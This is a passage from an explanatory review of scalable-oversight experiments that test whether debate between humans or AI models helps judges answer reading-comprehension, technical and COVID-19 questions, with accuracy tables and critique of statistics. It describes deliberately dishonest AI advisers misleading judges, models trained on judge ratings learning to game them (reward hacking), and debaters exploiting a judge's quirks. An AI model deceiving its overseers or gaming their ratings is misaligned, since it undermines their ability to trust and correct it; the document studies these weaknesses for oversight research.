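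The new format changed most of the features that might explain the earlier results:

| | One-turn experiment | Two-turn experiment | 2023 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quote |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | As many rounds as the judge wants |
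| Judge's role in the debate | None | None | Can question both debaters |
| Judge's verdict | One of two answers | An answer with a level of confidence, or no answer | A probability for each answer |
| Main comparison | Story and snippets | Story and snippets | A single adviser |

Judges also got feedback on their mistakes so they could learn from one debate to the next. Changing so much at once gave debate a better chance of working, but it also made it impossible to tell which change was responsible for any success.

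The plan in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also departed from OpenAI's rules by imposing no structure on the debate. Debaters would learn what persuades the judge, and the judge would learn which habits lead to accurate decisions. The judge would consider the whole exchange, whereas judges under OpenAI's recursive rules had to rule on one small claim.

Bowman described a third standard of success, under which judges should be right whenever they are confident, even if some debates don't produce an answer. If one debater argued better but hadn't fully made the case, the judge should put the probability at 50%. This is a stricter version of the abstention that NYU had tried in its two-turn experiment, where judges earned the most by answering once they were about 75% sure.

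Bowman acknowledged that this approach gives up on questions where even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complicated for any human judge. The 2018 proposal had aimed at those cases, but he thought researchers would have to solve further theoretical problems before debate could handle them. The use of stories also limited how much the new design could prove. Michael later pointed out that even with the story hidden from the judge, the debaters' whole advantage was about half an hour of reading.

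## Did later experiments with a different design get a different answer?

Most later experiments found that debate helps human judges, but none repeated the comparison between arguments and quotations alone that had come out negative in 2022. The first positive result with QuALITY stories came in November 2022, a month after the two-turn paper, from an experiment that involved no debate.

### Questioning one unreliable model

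Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story. They could search the text, as NYU's judges could, but could also chat with an AI model that had access to the whole story. The researchers did not instruct the model to mislead them, though it often made mistakes.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

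| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% |
| The model alone | 59.2% |
| The model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 76.8% |
| The same people's combined vote, weighted by confidence | 86.0% |

These figures leave out one of the five, who scored 89% without help and seemed to be an exceptionally fast reader. Leaving that person out makes the average gain look larger, because someone who already scores 89% has little room to improve.

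The results table has no margins of error. Even if the four remaining people always got the same questions right, leaving only 100 independent answers per condition, the standard error of the 28-point gain would be about 6.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 10-point lead over the model's best score could more easily be due to chance.

One participant's most reliable method was to ask the model a question and then request the passage that contained the answer. Even when the model paraphrased the passage, it often included a name or an unusual object that the participant could search for. The model was least useful on open-ended questions, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent details. Parrish and colleagues had suspected that such questions were especially hard for debate.

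People with five minutes and a searchable story can therefore benefit from help, which makes it harder to blame NYU's negative results on the time limit alone. But Bowman and colleagues compared assisted people with people who had only the story, whereas people in NYU's baseline also had useful quotations. Much of the model's help consisted of finding quotations, so some of its benefit may be what NYU's baseline already provided.

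Help also raised people's average confidence from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 76.8%. Their combined vote was overconfident, though. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, but only 88% of those answers were right, barely more than the 86% for all 100 questions.

### Hiding the story from the judge

NYU's next experiment ran from February to August 2023. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Judges saw only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted. The researchers used questions that QuALITY's readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer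 them.

After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. One who stops at once, says 90% and is right scores −0.15. Another round costs 0.05, so it is worth asking for only if the judge expects to learn more than that from it.

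In a consultancy, the judge questioned one adviser, who had twice the space per turn so that each round had as much text as a debate round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but with samples of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points.

Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal a crucial passage. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage without being asked. Debate's advantage may have come from showing the judge better-chosen text. It didn't come from showing more text, since advisers quoted 5.8% of the story on average and debaters quoted 3.5%.

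The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. They averaged −0.89 in debates, only slightly better than the −1 a judge would get by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. In consultancies they averaged −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this, but confident mistakes also lower scores sharply. A judge who gives the correct answer only a 1% chance loses 6.6 points.

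Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers, still with human judges. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. This was because judges could usually tell without an opponent's help when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer. When it was the only adviser, they were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% if it defended the correct one. GPT-4 also repeated itself, and 35% of the quoted text in its debates had already appeared, compared with 3% in debates between people.

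### How strong is the 2023 result?

The test behind *p* = 0.04 treats all the debates and consultancies as independent, but they weren't, because the same few people took part repeatedly and some stories and questions came up more than once. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled. The team began collecting debates in February but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of debaters changed during the study. If debaters or judges improved with practice, skill levels may have differed between the two conditions. Michael and colleagues disclose all this and report that checks on subsets of the data support their analysis.

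The consultancy baseline is a bigger problem. Kenton and colleagues, who also used it, think it is probably easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time. NYU's researchers chose that proportion to imitate the worst case of training an AI system on human ratings, in which the raters can't tell true answers from false ones.

But many real advisers are right more than half the time. If an adviser is right in 90% of cases, a judge who always believes it will also be right in 90%, which is better than the 84% that judges reached with debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent protects the judge against a deliberate liar, but not that debate is better than asking a good adviser.

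Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, is a harder baseline to beat. Kenton and colleagues say it resembles the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned a model that nobody had told to mislead them. NYU's 2023 experiment didn't include open consultancy.

The errors in the 2023 debates give some reason to expect better results in future debates. Judges were wrong in only 24 debates. In a third of these, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the honest debater could not answer the argument that had swayed them. A rule requiring one more round could prevent that. In 46%, the honest debater had missed important evidence in the story. (Some debates had both problems.) Better debaters would find the missed evidence, but they might also be better at lying.

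Obfuscated arguments, which had stopped OpenAI's team, weren't a significant problem in NYU's debates. But NYU's honest debaters could check any claim against the story, so this is only weak evidence that debate can overcome such arguments.

### AI debaters that argue well

After GPT-4's poor showing, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested in 2024 whether better AI debaters would make debate useful again. It used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn. A second prompt picked the version most likely to persuade a judge, and software marked which quotations really came from the story.

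The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing them for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, not for how often they were right. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with a consultancy and 88% with a debate. The questions came from the same collection NYU had used, and debate beat consultancy by the same 10 points as it had with human debaters.

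This experiment also shows which parts of NYU's new design weren't essential. In one version of the debates, the judge could comment and ask questions after each round, while in the other, the judge only read a finished transcript of three rounds. Both versions did better than consultancy. So judges can benefit from a debate without asking questions, and debaters can make useful arguments even when they know which round is the last.

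The finding in the study's title comes from its experiments with AI judges. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judge model chose the correct answer more often, because the honest side gained more than the dishonest side. When they made a single adviser more persuasive, the judge model became less accurate. This matches the 2018 proposal's prediction, at least for stories where the honest side can always find a real quotation.

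### Results with AI judges depend on the task

AI judges are cheaper than people, so researchers can test them on many more kinds of question. In the study of persuasive debaters, they were also much less accurate than people, scoring 48% without help, 54% with a consultancy and 76% with a debate. Their results can suggest why debate works in some settings but don't show how a person would judge.

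Kenton and colleagues used AI debaters and AI judges on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a less capable model.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate clearly helped when the text was hidden from the judge, though not as much as letting the judge read it. When nothing was hidden, debate helped a little or not at all. The number of turns made little difference.

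These results fit the idea that a quotation can close an information gap but not a skill gap. As another possible explanation, Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may be unusually bad at judging debates because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. They recommend comparing the results with those of human judges.

They also let the models choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the correct answer or a wrong one. With an opponent present, the judge trusted correct choices slightly less and wrong choices much less. The more accurate method therefore depends on how often the first model chooses correctly. For example, an opponent might make the judge reject an extra 5% of correct choices and an extra 30% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, adding the opponent lowers accuracy,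 because it loses 4.5 correct verdicts per hundred and prevents only 3 mistakes. If the model is right 70% of the time, adding the opponent raises accuracy, because it loses 3.5 correct verdicts and prevents 9 mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points to a similar limit. In its experiments, a judge model read a critic's argument and then decided whether a proposed solution was correct. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

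The evidence on whether rebuttals help is mixed. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a test with code, logic and mathematics, the judge did just as well with the proposed solution and the critic's opening speech as with a full exchange of rebuttals. But the critic was free to agree with the solution, so the two sides didn't always disagree. Extra rounds did help in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. When the researchers repeatedly selected arguments for their effect on one judge, the debaters sometimes began to exploit that judge's quirks, and adding rounds reduced the problem.

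### Judges who already have an opinion

Hardly any reader has a view on what happens in an obscure 1950s science fiction story, but judges often start with beliefs about real-world questions. Irving and Askell worried in 2019 that debaters would learn to exploit such beliefs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against the scientific literature. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 judges with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 who were sceptics. In each debate, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In each consultancy, a single copy argued one side. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

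| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, relative to consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. Compared with the judges' initial accuracy, debate improved both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Advisers talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

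For the sceptics, debate's 4.7-point advantage over consultancy could easily be due to chance. The main text gives *p* = 0.2, although a chart caption lists the same difference as significant. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated judgments by the same people, debate's advantage did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.13).

Judges also reported their confidence, which the researchers evaluated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser, they scored 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50%.

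In 2026, Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that few people know well. Each judge read only one debate, a finished transcript with three short turns per side, so nobody could improve with practice. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The two groups started 10 points apart, and judges who start below 50% have more room to improve, so it is safer to compare where they finished, about 9 points apart. The percentages correspond to 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies, and with groups that small, the 95% confidence interval for this 9-point difference is about −6 to 24 points. The experiment is good evidence that debate improved on the judges' own beliefs, but it doesn't establish that debate beats a single adviser.

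Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related topic instead of the one debated. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an accident. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

### Several judges and trained debaters

Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining human verdicts. They cite an August 2025 call for alignment research as one source of the idea that several judges might do better than one. The call came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and listed cognitive science among its priorities.

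A vote weighted by each judge's confidence worked best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges talk to each other after reading the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). The researchers produced the votes by regrouping judges they had already tested, so the voting result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Confidence also helped identify which verdicts were right. Of the judges who had read a debate on the topic, either for a solo verdict or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. NYU had hoped in 2022 that judges would know when to abstain, and these judges did to some extent. But using only the confident verdicts would mean discarding almost three quarters of the total, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

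Experiments like these ask off-the-shelf models to debate. The 2018 proposal was to *train* models by debate, and by 2026 several groups were doing so, though with AI judges. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant gain in a judge's accuracy from this kind of training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, compares debate training with ordinary training on mathematics problems. When a single model trained on a judge model's ratings, the ratings kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell, because the model had learned to produce answers that the judge rated highly even when they were wrong. Training with debate could reduce this problem, and accuracy rose along with the ratings.

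A July 2026 post, *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, reports that debate training made the proposed answers more accurate but that debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so the benefit isn't assured.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, proposes changes to the rules of debate but doesn't test whether they help. It recommends borrowing from American policy debate, which separates speeches that build a case from rebuttals and cross-examination. A former competitor commenting on the post admits that the arguments in policy debate are often ridiculous, but thinks its rules are still a useful model because people have spent years trying to game them too. OpenAI's team had arrived at some of the same features by trial and error in 2019.

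### Which explanations for the 2022 results gained support?

The table shows how much more accurate human judges were after a debate than they were without help or after a consultancy. "Without help" means guessing in the 2023 experiment, a separate test without the story in the 2024 experiment, and the judges' first answers in the last two experiments.

| Experiment | Debaters | Gain over no help | Gain over consultancy |
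|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 34 points | 10 points |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 28 points | −2 points |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 28 points | 10 points |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, 2025 | GPT-4o | 7 points | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 9 points |

Help improved judges' accuracy most where the researchers hid the story from them. This supports NYU's explanation that the 2022 judges learned too little from the arguments because they could search the text themselves. Kenton and colleagues' experiments with AI judges support it more directly, because they showed the same pattern under a single set of rules. But a judge who can't see the story will benefit from almost any source of facts about it. Judges scored 28 points above guessing even with GPT-4's clumsy debates,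 which were no better than a single adviser.

The results in the table don't show whether arguments add anything to the quotations, which was NYU's question in 2022. If the 2023 judges had seen only the debaters' quotations, without the surrounding prose, they might still have scored 84%, or they might have scored 65%. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, which shows that a second side helps, but that side adds both arguments and evidence, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

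Two other explanations for NYU's negative results look weaker than they did in 2022. Judges who could neither ask questions nor extend the debate still benefited from it in 2024 and 2026, so a lack of interaction can't fully explain the results. It is also harder to claim that people are simply bad at weighing arguments. In 2023, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. But these judges could check the arguments against verified quotations, so their success may not carry over to questions that quotations can't settle.

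The effects of practice, careful question selection and extra turns are still hard to separate. The 2023 and 2024 experiments trained their judges or gave them feedback, removed ambiguous questions, allowed several rounds and hid the story. The COVID-19 and 2026 experiments used less practised judges and found smaller gains compared with no help, but they also covered different topics and hid no story. Separating these causes would require an experiment that changes one thing at a time. The most direct one would give one group of judges the quotations from a set of debates and another group the full transcripts, with the story hidden from both.
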